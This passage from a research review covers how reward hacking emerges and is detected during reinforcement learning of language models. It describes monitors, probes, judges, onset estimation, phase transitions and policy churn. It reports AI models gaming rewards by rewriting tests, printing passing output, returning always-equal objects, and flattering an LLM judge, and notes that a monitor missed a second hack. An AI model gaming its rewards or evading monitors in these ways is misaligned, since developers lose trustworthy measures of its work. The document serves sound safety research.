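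Penalties need careful tuning too. Light penalties did nothing to stop the hacking. Under the heaviest penalty, which increased with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only incorrect answers.

Wong and colleagues used these results to improve the monitors in the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds to flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either chose a stronger judge or switched the probe from penalties to screening. The table shows how much each monitor reduced the hacking rate compared with no monitor.

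| Environment | Monitor | Simple version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | no reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | no reduction | 86.2 points |

The improved judge removed almost all the invented biographies, and both improved monitors reduced medical hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The biography probe remained weak. It had caught 68% of hacks in examples collected beforehand, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became common.

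Wong and colleagues set these monitors' thresholds using labelled examples from the same environments, including known hacks. Known hacks helped even more in the coding environment, where a probe trained on answers from three hacked runs completely prevented hacking when they repeated those runs. To collect such examples, a developer would first have to let a few runs go wrong. Wong and colleagues recommend monitoring alongside careful design of the environment, not instead of it.

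### Hacks that please a judge

Hidden tests need a right answer. Many tasks, such as giving health advice, don't have a single right answer, so developers use a language model as a judge to score each response against a list of criteria. The model in training can then learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with planted quirks in CHERRL, an environment they built to study this problem. It computes the training reward as

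$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where J_clean is an ordinary judge's score and b is 1 if a second judge finds the quirk in the response and 0 otherwise. Recording both parts shows how much of the reward comes from the quirk. Wang and colleagues planted four quirks: favoured words, kindly phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. They tried each on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and six of the eight runs ended in hacking.

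The harmless-looking hacks can do real damage. Training without a quirk raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

These quirks are also hard to spot in a single response, because a polite closing line is normal. Quirks that tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps generally became dominant sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good work. An early hack of this kind may therefore look much like an improvement.

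Wang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the onset from training logs, without access to the clean score or the planted quirk. A fixed monitor read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. A more flexible detector, a language-model agent, could search the logs and run its own calculations. It typically compared early and late responses, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it occurred at different steps, and narrowed its search to the period when the count rose.

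| Task and quirk | Reference onset | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health, kindly phrases | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |

The agent found all six hacks, and its onset estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the reference onset could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. The fixed monitor missed three runs, and showing it the scores as well didn't help.

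The agent dated the hacks more accurately than it explained them. In the health run that rewarded a stock closing phrase, its date was only five steps off and it cited the phrase as evidence, but it labelled the hack "length inflation". Its tools also included checks for familiar kinds of shortcut, so it had some idea what to look for. Because all six logs contained a hack, the test can't measure how often the agent would report a hack in runs without one.

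An earlier trial with a different language model shows why the intermediate checkpoints matter. That agent mostly compared the beginning of a run with the end, and it recognised the hack but placed the onset at the last checkpoint, step 631, when the reference was step 116. The successful searches show that an agent can date a hack from the outputs, but they took place after training had finished, so they don't show that it can do so in time to intervene.

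### Estimating hacks before they are common

Checking ordinary rollouts can't reveal a hack that hasn't yet appeared in them. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to address this by estimating, while hacks are still rare, how likely a model is to hack.

The method starts with a copy of the model, which learns from examples of hacked code with no written reasoning. The copy then solves problems with reasoning, and the first few words of that reasoning become the opening for the original model, which continues from there. These openings make hacks more common, so the estimate has to correct for them by importance sampling, the same weighting that S-REINFORCE uses. For m attempts at a problem, the estimated probability of a hack is

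$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i ends in a hack and 0 otherwise, p(yᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write the opening yᵢ, and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the copy would. If the copy writes an opening once in a thousand attempts and the original writes it once in a million, a hack that follows it counts as a thousandth of a hack.

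EleutherAI tried this on GPT-OSS-20B as it learned to exploit flawed graders for programming problems. They trained the model on examples instead of with reinforcement learning, which made the experiments cheaper and the learning more predictable. The table compares the estimates with the rates measured in ordinary attempts.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
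| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Early probability estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, and later ones could exceed 100%, so a developer can't conclude from a low estimate that a run is safe.

The early errors arise because the openings steer the model towards planning a hack, whereas most early hacks seem to have been accidents. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of hacks followed reasoning with no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", and by checkpoint 44 the share had fallen to 16.7%. A monitor that looks for stated intentions would probably miss many of the first hacks, even when a test of the code would catch them.

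The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI measured how fast the estimate for each kind of exploit rose over the first few checkpoints, and used that rate to predict whether the model would eventually use that exploit in more than 10% of attempts. The AUROC was 0.90 with the least data and 1.00 with slightly more. With openings written by another company's language model, it was only 0.27 and 0.52.

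The prediction task was easy, however. Of the 16 cases, 10 were negative, and 8 of those came from models that had never trained on exploits. The method mostly had to distinguish a model learning to hack from models learning something else. EleutherAI also acknowledges that a model in a real training run could find a kind of exploit that nobody is monitoring.

### Hacks nobody thought to look for

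The main reply to those who favour direct checks is that a check usually finds only the hacks somebody thought to look for. EleutherAI's method needs examples of hacked code, and IR³ and Deng and colleagues' simulator also rely on knowing the hack in advance. Supporters of surrogates argue that a surrogate might show that the policy has started to depend on something new, even if nobody has a name for it.

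In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a narrow check can miss. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of hack, with a monitor that detected only one. When they penalised flagged answers, that hack disappeared, but a different one appeared in about 26% of rollouts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Ward and colleagues note that someone who relied on the monitor "might incorrectly conclude that this policy is hack-free".

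They knew better because they also ran a separate test of each solution, which the model couldn't alter. That test exposed wrong answers without anyone having to describe the second hack. If a task has a checkable answer, a direct check can catch hacks that nobody anticipated. Developers can sometimes use such a test as the reward, but a thorough test may be too slow or expensive to run on every rollout and still be practical to run on a sample.

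The argument for surrogates is stronger where no such test exists, but little evidence supports it. The decision tree for Pong exposed an unexpected strategy, but the agent it described had already finished training and wasn't hacking its reward.

The Diplomacy analysis by Yan and colleagues is closer to what supporters have in mind. It found the duplicate messages and diary entries, as well as language switches, garbled text and bugs in the game environment, without anyone naming a hack in advance. But it used only the transcripts, so it was a sophisticated check of outputs, not a surrogate of the policy. The same is true of the agent that searched the CHERRL logs. Both are good evidence for comparing rollouts from different stages of training, and neither required imitating the policy.

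Noticing an unnamed change also doesn't show that it is a hack. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tests whether the records of one policy can show what kind of change produced another policy. The policies are small language models that play the word-guessing game Wordle. Seven attempts to make hacking emerge through reinforcement learning failed, so the hacking policies learned from a scripted teacher that collected points for partial clues. The strongest hacking policy solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from, but it took longer, and a score that rewards quick solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207. It would have passed a direct check that only counted solved games.

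The test reweights the old policy's games to estimate how well a new policy would play. This works only if the old policy sometimes made the choices the new one prefers. The effective sample size, which measures how much of the old data still counts, fell to 0.00 for every hacking policy. But it also fell to 0.03 for the best honest improver, which is too low for a reliable estimate. None of six diagnostics met the standard set in advance for distinguishing hacking from harmless change.

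Another measure, the share of a policy's choices that the old policy almost never made, looked more promising. It was at most 5% for harmless policies, 12% for one that was simply bad, and 15% to 16% for the hacking policies. This result is tentative because it comes from one random seed and only a few policies. An honest policy with unusual preferences might also score just as high.

Cross-checkpoint agreement has the same limitation, because it can drop just as far when an agent discovers a better strategy as when it discovers a hack. After a drop, the refitted surrogate's rules could help an engineer decide which rollouts to inspect. The engineer would still need to look at those rollouts, or test their results, to find out whether the agent was cheating.

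## Are strategy changes sudden?

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. If an agent drifts from honest work to reward hacking over thousands of updates, someone monitoring the run has a good chance of noticing and stepping in. If the switch takes five updates, it may be over before the next surrogate is fitted. Monitoring would still help identify when the change happened and which checkpoint to return to, but the agent would already have hacked the reward.

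The speed of change therefore matters to all three positions. Sudden shifts strengthen the case for direct checks, which can run on every batch of rollouts without refitting. They also strengthen the case for examining only the final policy, since much of what a developer could learn during the run would arrive too late to use. Gradual shifts favour surrogates, but comparing neighbouring checkpoints can miss them. If 2% of a policy's actions change between each checkpoint and the next, every surrogate will match the next policy almost as well as the one it was fitted to. After 20 checkpoints, up to 40% of the actions may have changed without any visible drop in agreement between neighbours. An engineer therefore also has to compare the current policy with a surrogate from much earlier.

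### Sharp drops between agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is one of the first systematic studies of when reward hacking appears. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on the flawed rewards and measured how much true reward the agents earned. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular size. They call these sharp drops phase transitions.

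In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car on a ramp leading onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway could keep moving. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car never reached its destination. The blood sugar task was the one case of decline without a sharp break. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the health risk but cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

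Pan and colleagues give good evidence that a somewhat more capable agent can behave very differently, but only weak evidence about how quickly an agent changes during training. They write that phase transitions come with "little prior warning", but their main evidence compares separately trained agents, whose networks differ in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. A sharp drop from one size to the next doesn't show how quickly any single agent changed as it trained. They did vary the length of training in Riverraid, where the true reward at first rose with the flawed one and later fell, but that game isn't among the four cases with a sharp transition.

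Pan and colleagues' attempt to detect the bad policies is closer to what a monitor would do. Their detector runs the suspect policy and, in the states that policy visits, compares its action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, usually a small network that a person has judged acceptable. This resembles cross-checkpoint agreement, with the trusted policy in place of an old surrogate. One version had an AUROC of 0.89 on a task with a traffic bottleneck, but only 0.53 on the ramp task and 0.45 on the pandemic task, no better than guessing. Every detector they report scored below 0.6 on at least one task. The test sets were small, with 10 to 23 policies each, but the size of a change in behaviour was still an unreliable sign of hacking.

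### Three phases in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* follows individual training runs from start to finish. The agent is a mouse on an open 11-by-11 grid. It earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and its return is larger if it gets there sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest, so a mouse that always went to the corner would do fairly well.

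Most runs passed through three phases:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top left corner, and passed through the cheese if that lay on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The policy stayed nearly constant for long stretches, with fairly rapid changes in between. The researchers tracked performance by regret, the best possible return minus the agent's own. With only 14,520 possible states, they could calculate it exactly. Plotted over training, regret falls in steps.

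They also estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a policy is. The idea is to take the network's weights at a checkpoint and ask how much room they have to move before performance gets noticeably worse. A simple policy leaves a lot of room, because many different weight settings produce it. A complex policy works only if the weights are set quite precisely. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is within ε of the checkpoint's. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly varying factor,

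$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where λ is the local learning coefficient. If λ is 1, halving the tolerance ε halves the volume. If λ is 10, halving the tolerance leaves only about a thousandth of it.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network, so the researchers pushed the weights around at random, with a pull back towards the checkpoint, and recorded how much the regret rose on average. Over 25 runs, the estimates of the coefficient averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, so the coefficient rose in steps while the regret fell in steps.

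The researchers had predicted this pattern from the mathematics of an idealised learner that weighs all possible policies against each other. After n episodes, that learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where G is the policy's regret. Early on, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. As n grows, the first term outweighs the second and the better policy takes over, at a point n\* that satisfies

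$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in } \lambda}{\text{difference in } G}.$$

The coefficients of the first two phases differ by 98. For example, if their regrets differed by 0.1, the right side would be 980 and the switch would come after about 8,900 episodes. The switch is abrupt because the learner's preference depends exponentially on the total, so a small change in the balance has a large effect. Real agents learn by small updates to one set of weights, and the researchers leave open how closely this resembles the idealised process.

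The coefficient has two weaknesses as a warning signal. It rose during the transitions, as the regret fell, and the study doesn't report that it rose first. It also drifted downwards late in the third phase, when the policy was barely changing. But it sometimes reflected a change that didn't show up in the regret. When the researchers measured both only in episodes with the cheese in the corner, the regret was zero in the second and third phases, yet the coefficient often spiked at the transition between them. Those estimates were much noisier than the main ones.

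A shift can be sudden within a run and still be predictable from other runs. The number of updates it took to get from the first phase to the second closely fitted

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

where α is the share of episodes with the cheese in a random square and γ is the discount factor. At the main settings (α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98), this gives about 988 updates. Across all the settings, the worst error was 9.1%. The dates themselves depend partly on a definition, because the researchers counted a policy as being in a phase once it was close enough to that phase's ideal behaviour. A stricter cut-off lengthened the measured gap between the first two phases by up to 43%.

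### Why steady learning can look sudden

Some of the suddenness is simply a result of how policy gradients work. Suppose an agent has only two behaviours, hacking and honest work, and that hacking earns Δ more reward on average. The agent hacks with probability p, which it computes from a score θ using a softmax. With two behaviours, this is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

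The score θ is the log-odds of hacking. The agent's average reward is a constant plus pΔ, and its slope with respect to θ is Δp(1 − p). Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE move θ up this slope at a learning rate η:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Both effects make a rare behaviour slow to change. If an agent seldom hacks, training has few hacks to reinforce, and when the probability p is close to zero, even a large change in the score barely changes it. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same squared terms for a small choice problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives an equation of the same form for GRPO, with Δ replaced by the gap between the average normalised rewards of the two behaviours.

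The time to get from one rate to another is proportional to the difference between their values of

$$T(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

T is about −108.2 when 1% of rollouts are hacks, −13.3 at 10% and 0 at 50%. The rise from 1% to 10% therefore takes 94.9 of the 108.2 units of time between 1% and 50%, or 88%. The table scales time so that the onset, when half of the rollouts are hacks, falls at step 1,000.

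| Step | Hacking rate | Log-odds | Rollouts per hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −4.60 | 100 |
| 475 | 2% | −3.89 | 50 |
| 770 | 5% | −2.94 | 20 |
| 877 | 10% | −2.20 | 10 |
| 940 | 20% | −1.39 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 1,060 | 80% | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 1,123 | 90% | 2.20 | 1.11 |

The hacking rate barely changes for 770 steps, and then hacking takes over within a couple of hundred more, even though the learning rule and the rewards stay the same throughout. The log-odds show more of the early change. By step 877, the log-odds have covered 52% of the distance to their value at onset, while the rate has covered only 18%. The log-odds also speed up, changing about 25 times as fast at onset as at the start, compared with about 640 times for the rate.

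The last column is the most useful for forecasting because it falls in nearly a straight line while hacking is rare. Extending a line through the values at steps 0 and 475 would predict onset at about step 931, only 7% too early. But such low rates are hard to measure. With 256 rollouts per step, rates of 1% and 2% correspond to about 2.6 and 5.1 hacks, a difference that chance variation can easily hide. Pooling ten steps gives about 26 and 51 hacks, which are much easier to tell apart.

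The slow start is specific to learning from the agent's own attempts. If the agent learned from examples of the hack, every example would push the score up, however rarely the agent hacked by itself. At the same learning rate and with Δ equal to 1, its hacking rate would rise from 1% to 50% about 19 times faster, and spend only 45% of that time below 10%. Schaul and colleagues attribute the long plateaus of reinforcement learning partly to this dependence on the agent's own behaviour. EleutherAI's early estimates of hacking came from models that learned from examples, so their timing may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

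### Where real training departs from the model

GRPO usually divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group, which boosts rare successes. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, a single success among 16 attempts gets about 3.9 times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. The boost is the same whether the success earned 1 point more than the failures or only 0.1, and the recipe leaves out the division for this reason. In the two-behaviour model with large groups, dividing by the spread turns the squares into powers of 1.5:

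$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto \left[p(1-p)\right]^{3/2}.$$

The time spent below 10% then drops from 88% of the wait to 73%. The takeover still looks abrupt, but less so.

Chance also matters more than the smooth equation suggests. At a hacking rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain any hack, and the other groups cannot reinforce it. If the rate is 0.01% and each step uses 256 rollouts, the first hack takes 39 steps to appear on average, and far longer in some runs. Hacking can therefore begin at very different times in two runs with identical settings.

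With more than two behaviours, the one that eventually dominates can become rarer at first. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with a series of states. The score of the best action in a later state keeps falling until the policy has improved enough in an earlier state. An engineer who tracked only that action would conclude that training was eliminating it.

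Different tasks can hold each other back as well. Schaul and colleagues studied an agent with two tasks that share one adjustable number, so that improving at either makes the other worse. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the right action in each task, and write u₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). The first probability then changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = u_1\,(2u_1 - u_2).$$

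Suppose J₁ is 5% and J₂ is 30%. Then u₁ is about 0.05 and u₂ is 0.21, so the bracket is negative and the agent gets worse at task 1 while it learns task 2. Once it has mastered task 2, u₂ falls to zero and the agent can improve quickly at task 1. The learning curve then has a plateau followed by a jump, even though neither task changed. In runs with eight competing tasks, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

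### A retreat and a return

The equation also treats Δ as fixed, but the reward from hacking can change during training, as it did in the coding runs that Wu and Tang studied. The models first tried to hack by rewriting tests, but their own code failed the rewritten tests, and they gave up this approach at about step 10. They then made mostly honest attempts until about step 25, when they returned to hacking with print statements that always passed. By the end of training, the two models hacked 99.9% and 78.9% of a separate set of problems.

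Each step used 256 rollouts, so the honest phase covered about 3,800 attempts but only 15 of the 200 steps. A developer checking every step would have had time to see it, but a surrogate refitted every 50 steps would have missed both the retreat and the return.

The reversal is easier to understand if we treat rewriting the tests as two behaviours. Rewrites with checks that failed earned at most the half point for code that compiled. Honest attempts occasionally earned the full 3.5 points, so they became more common. Rewrites with print statements earned 3.5 points almost every time and would have spread as soon as a few appeared. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase helped the models learn what a passable output looks like. Alternatively, the print statements may have been spreading from the start but were too rare to notice. At 1%, they would have appeared in only two or three rollouts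 per step. Counting them separately from the first step would help to decide between these explanations.

The growth equation fits Wu and Tang's finding that hacking took over sooner when fewer correct solutions counted towards each update. Less reward for honest solutions increases Δ, so hacking grows faster.

Wu and Tang's "shortcut" score stayed flat when the models couldn't edit the tests. But they don't show that the score rose before the hacking did, so it is better evidence that a model is already hacking than that it will start to.

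### Predicting onset from other runs

If the growth equation were the whole story, the starting rate would largely determine the onset. An agent that began at 0.1% would take about nine times as long to reach half as one that began at 1%. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues recorded don't follow this rule, since a higher starting rate did not necessarily mean an earlier onset. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. (For the test-rewriting loophole, they count failed attempts as hacks too.)

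SimHack, their simulator, is in effect a much richer version of the growth equation. It updates log-odds rather than probabilities and, like GRPO, weights each outcome by its reward relative to other attempts at the same problem. But it models training dynamics and contains no description of the policy, so it isn't a surrogate in the sense of a readable tree or formula. For example, it can predict when half of the rollouts will contain hacks, but it can't show which features of a problem lead the model to hack.

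Deng and colleagues also tested how well SimHack ranks training recipes by onset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for predictions from five real runs of each recipe. SimHack's average error in predicting the median onset was 11.3% across eight recipes. This figure is slightly too low because both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a low learning rate. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case the evaluation counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

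In their runs, hacking also tended to start earlier when the model had more attempts per problem, presumably because it had more chances to stumble on a rare hack. Starting with the easiest problems had a similar effect, perhaps because it left the hard ones, where honest attempts rarely earn reward, for later. In a second set of runs, the model could see some of the tests and earn full reward by passing only those. Wrong programs that happened to pass were relatively common at first. Programs with the expected answers written into them were much rarer but eventually dominated, so a developer monitoring only the most common early shortcut would have missed the one that took over.

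### Sudden in behaviour or only in the measure

The mouse in the gridworld made the same moves for long periods, then adopted a different route over a comparatively short part of training. The coding models' retreat was also a real change in behaviour, since the majority of rollouts went from one approach to another within a few steps. Pan and colleagues found sharp drops as network size changes, but their study can't show whether the drops would be sudden during training.

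By contrast, when a hack starts out rare and takes over, the hacking rate can appear to jump even when the number of rollouts per hack has been falling steadily for hundreds of steps. Developers can check for this by replotting the data as log-odds or rollouts per hack. They can also save checkpoints more often around the apparent jump. If the change then spans many checkpoints, it was sudden only relative to the original spacing.

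A surrogate fitted to preferred actions can jump suddenly even when the agent's strategy changes gradually. In the run from the table above, this surrogate would stay the same for 1,000 steps and then reverse completely. A surrogate fitted to probabilities could show the rise from 1% to 10% over the first 877 steps, if it had enough data to detect such small changes.

A smooth reward curve doesn't rule out a shift either. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and Singhal, 2026) fitted a simple formula to the reward curves of three language models and explained at least 91% of the variation. But it notes that the reward curve alone can't distinguish reward hacking from several other problems, such as unstable training or a policy that has narrowed to a few outputs.

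### Signals that move before the reward

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of advance warning. The three researchers, who also worked on IR³, trained language models on programming problems with a test system that had three loopholes. One loophole let a solution pass every comparison by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A second, complete set of tests measured the true reward but was not used in training. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

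At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of finished solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the tests might be exploited. Two other language models scored the answers. The researchers also looked for directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to these three abilities. The table gives the training step at which each ability appeared in the main 14-billion-parameter model.

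| Ability | In internal activity | In answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two successive evaluations, began at about step 164. A combined score, the share of hacked solutions on which the model showed all three abilities, had passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, at about step 124.

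The size of the lead depends on the thresholds. The hacking rate passes 5% before it reaches 25%, so counting hacks with a lower threshold would also have given some warning. Beigi and colleagues addressed this by comparing checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the combined score was low and 37% if it was high. The score therefore appears to contain information that the current hacking rate doesn't.

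It's less clear that the score reveals the problem earlier than a direct check of the true reward. The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and fell to 12% by the end. The decline began before the combined score reached its threshold, around the time the model learned to explain exploits. A developer who ran the complete tests on a sample of rollouts might have noticed the problem just as early. The first two abilities did appear well before the peak, but a model that is learning to program honestly could easily acquire them too. The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, because they extracted the internal directions from the checkpoint at step 200 and then applied them to earlier ones.

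The score also failed to track behaviour when hacking declined. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the true reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. When they brought the flawed reward back after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to reflect the model's ability to hack more than how much it is hacking, so it is a useful sign of risk but a poor way to date a strategy shift.

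Other internal measures can change even when the model is not about to start hacking. In one of the runs by Wong and colleagues, a probe flagged many honest answers, and training penalised those answers. The model never hacked, but its internal activity drifted steadily until, by step 400, the probe flagged almost nothing. The drift did not mean that the model had changed strategy. Nor was the lack of flags reassuring, since tests on known hacks suggested that by then the probe would probably have missed real ones.

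Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a different kind of early signal. Within a single response, the model's internal state began to resemble the states typical of hacking before the model wrote the first words that a judge marked as part of a hack. This signal could give a system time to stop that response, but it doesn't indicate whether hacking will become more common over the next hundred training steps.

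None of these measures comes from a surrogate that imitates the policy, and no published study appears to show such a surrogate changing before the reward does. Such a surrogate learns from rollouts, so it can't reproduce a behaviour the policy hasn't yet shown. It could still give early warning if a behaviour is spreading but remains too rare to affect the average reward, because a surrogate fitted to probabilities might pick it up. It could also detect a new approach before that approach raises the reward, as when Wu and Tang's models first tried to rewrite the tests.

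## Does a change in the surrogate mean a change in the agent?

A surrogate fitted at one checkpoint rarely looks exactly like the one before it, and an engineer has to decide whether the difference means anything. It can arise for four reasons:

- The agent's strategy has shifted.
- The agent's preferred actions are changing from one update to the next, often without making it perform any better, which researchers call policy churn.
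- The agent is visiting different states, so the surrogate describes a different part of the task.
- The fitting procedure is unstable and produces different surrogates for the same policy.

An engineer who treats every change in the surrogate as a change in the agent's strategy will raise many false alarms. The engineer can also miss real changes, because a surrogate can stay the same while the agent changes.

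### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an agent's preferred action changes. They studied value-based agents, which estimate the return from each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, on 15 Atari games. Their measure of the change in one state is

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\right|.$$

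For a policy that always takes its preferred action, W is 1 if that action has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The average of W over many states is then the share of states with a new preferred action.

A single update to a deep Q-network changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. For R2D2, a larger agent with a memory of earlier frames, it was about 6%. Even after the score had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions. At a rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times per state. Practitioners expected much slower change. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them how many updates it would take to change 10% of preferred actions, the median answer was 1,000.

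They attribute churn mainly to the combination of deep networks, where any update can change the output in every state, and noisy updates, each based on a small batch of examples. Churn dropped sharply when they froze all but the last layer of the network, but keeping the training data the same made little difference. Churn was also lower with an algorithm that widens the gap between the estimated value of the best action and those of the others, since small errors are then less likely to reverse their order.

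In most games, the share of states on which two R2D2 policies disagreed rose quickly with the number of updates between them and then levelled off, generally at 20% to 60%. Policies 100 updates apart differed little more than policies 20 updates apart, which suggests that a limited set of states kept changing back and forth. If each update had changed a fresh random set of states, policies 100 updates apart would have disagreed almost everywhere. For an agent like this, an old surrogate could match the new policy on only 60% of states even though the strategy was the same.

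An engineer can also use this levelling off to test for a strategy shift, by plotting the disagreement between checkpoints against the number of updates that separate them. Churn alone should make the curve rise and then flatten, while a gradual shift should keep it rising. After a sudden shift, every earlier checkpoint should disagree with every later one more than usual, while checkpoints on the same side of the shift should agree as well as before.

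Churn also tends to occur where it does little harm. In Catch, a toy game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, Schaul and colleagues could calculate the true value of every action. Long after the agent had mastered the game, most changes in its preferred action were in states where the ball was still high and any move was good enough. In states where the next move decided the game, the preferred action changed less and less often.

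A monitor could therefore give each disagreement a weight that depends on what is at stake. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, use a suitable measure when they build surrogates, the value that the agent expects to lose by taking action a:

$$\delta = \left|\hat{Q}(s,a) - \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s,a')\right|$$

Each disagreement can be weighted by the difference between the agent's value estimates for the two actions. If the agent values its two best actions at 5.0 and 4.9, swapping them counts as 0.1, while a swap that loses the game counts for much more. This weighting has a serious flaw for detecting reward hacking, because the values are estimates of the measured reward, so a switch from honest work to a hack that earns the same reward would count as nothing. It seems best to report the disagreement both with and without the weights.

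### Churn beyond value-based agents

The figures of 10% and 5% come from agents that switch to a new action as soon as its estimated value is highest. In one preliminary experiment on Atari, Schaul and colleagues found a similar amount of churn in a policy-gradient agent, although such agents adjust action probabilities and so might be expected to change more smoothly. The churn fell to zero as the learning rate approached zero.

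Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in PPO and in two other common algorithms on simulated robots. They define it as the average change on a set B of reference states that were not in the batch used for the update:

$$C = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} d\left(\pi'(s), \pi(s)\right)$$

Here d measures the distance between actions or between action probabilities. A robot's actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, so the results cannot be expressed as a share of states. PPO limits how much an update can change the probabilities of actions in its own batch. The limit doesn't cover other states, where the policy can change more without any warning.

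Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalising changes on a second batch of states, and their agents usually learned better. For a simulated four-legged robot with a network four times the normal width, the penalty raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917. Much of the original churn was evidently unnecessary. The penalty might also make successive surrogates easier to compare, but it changes how the agent learns, and churn sometimes helps an agent explore. In most of the Atari games that Schaul and colleagues tested, performance collapsed when they removed both churn and deliberate random moves.

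*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measured how a single GRPO update to a language model changed token probabilities on a fixed batch of rollouts. The probabilities shifted in much the same pattern in successful and unsuccessful rollouts, although the update is supposed to make the successful ones more likely and the others less so. Much of an update's effect on individual tokens may therefore have little to do with whether the attempt succeeded, which resembles churn. The paper also warns that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same model, so an engineer should use the same program to measure them before and after the update.

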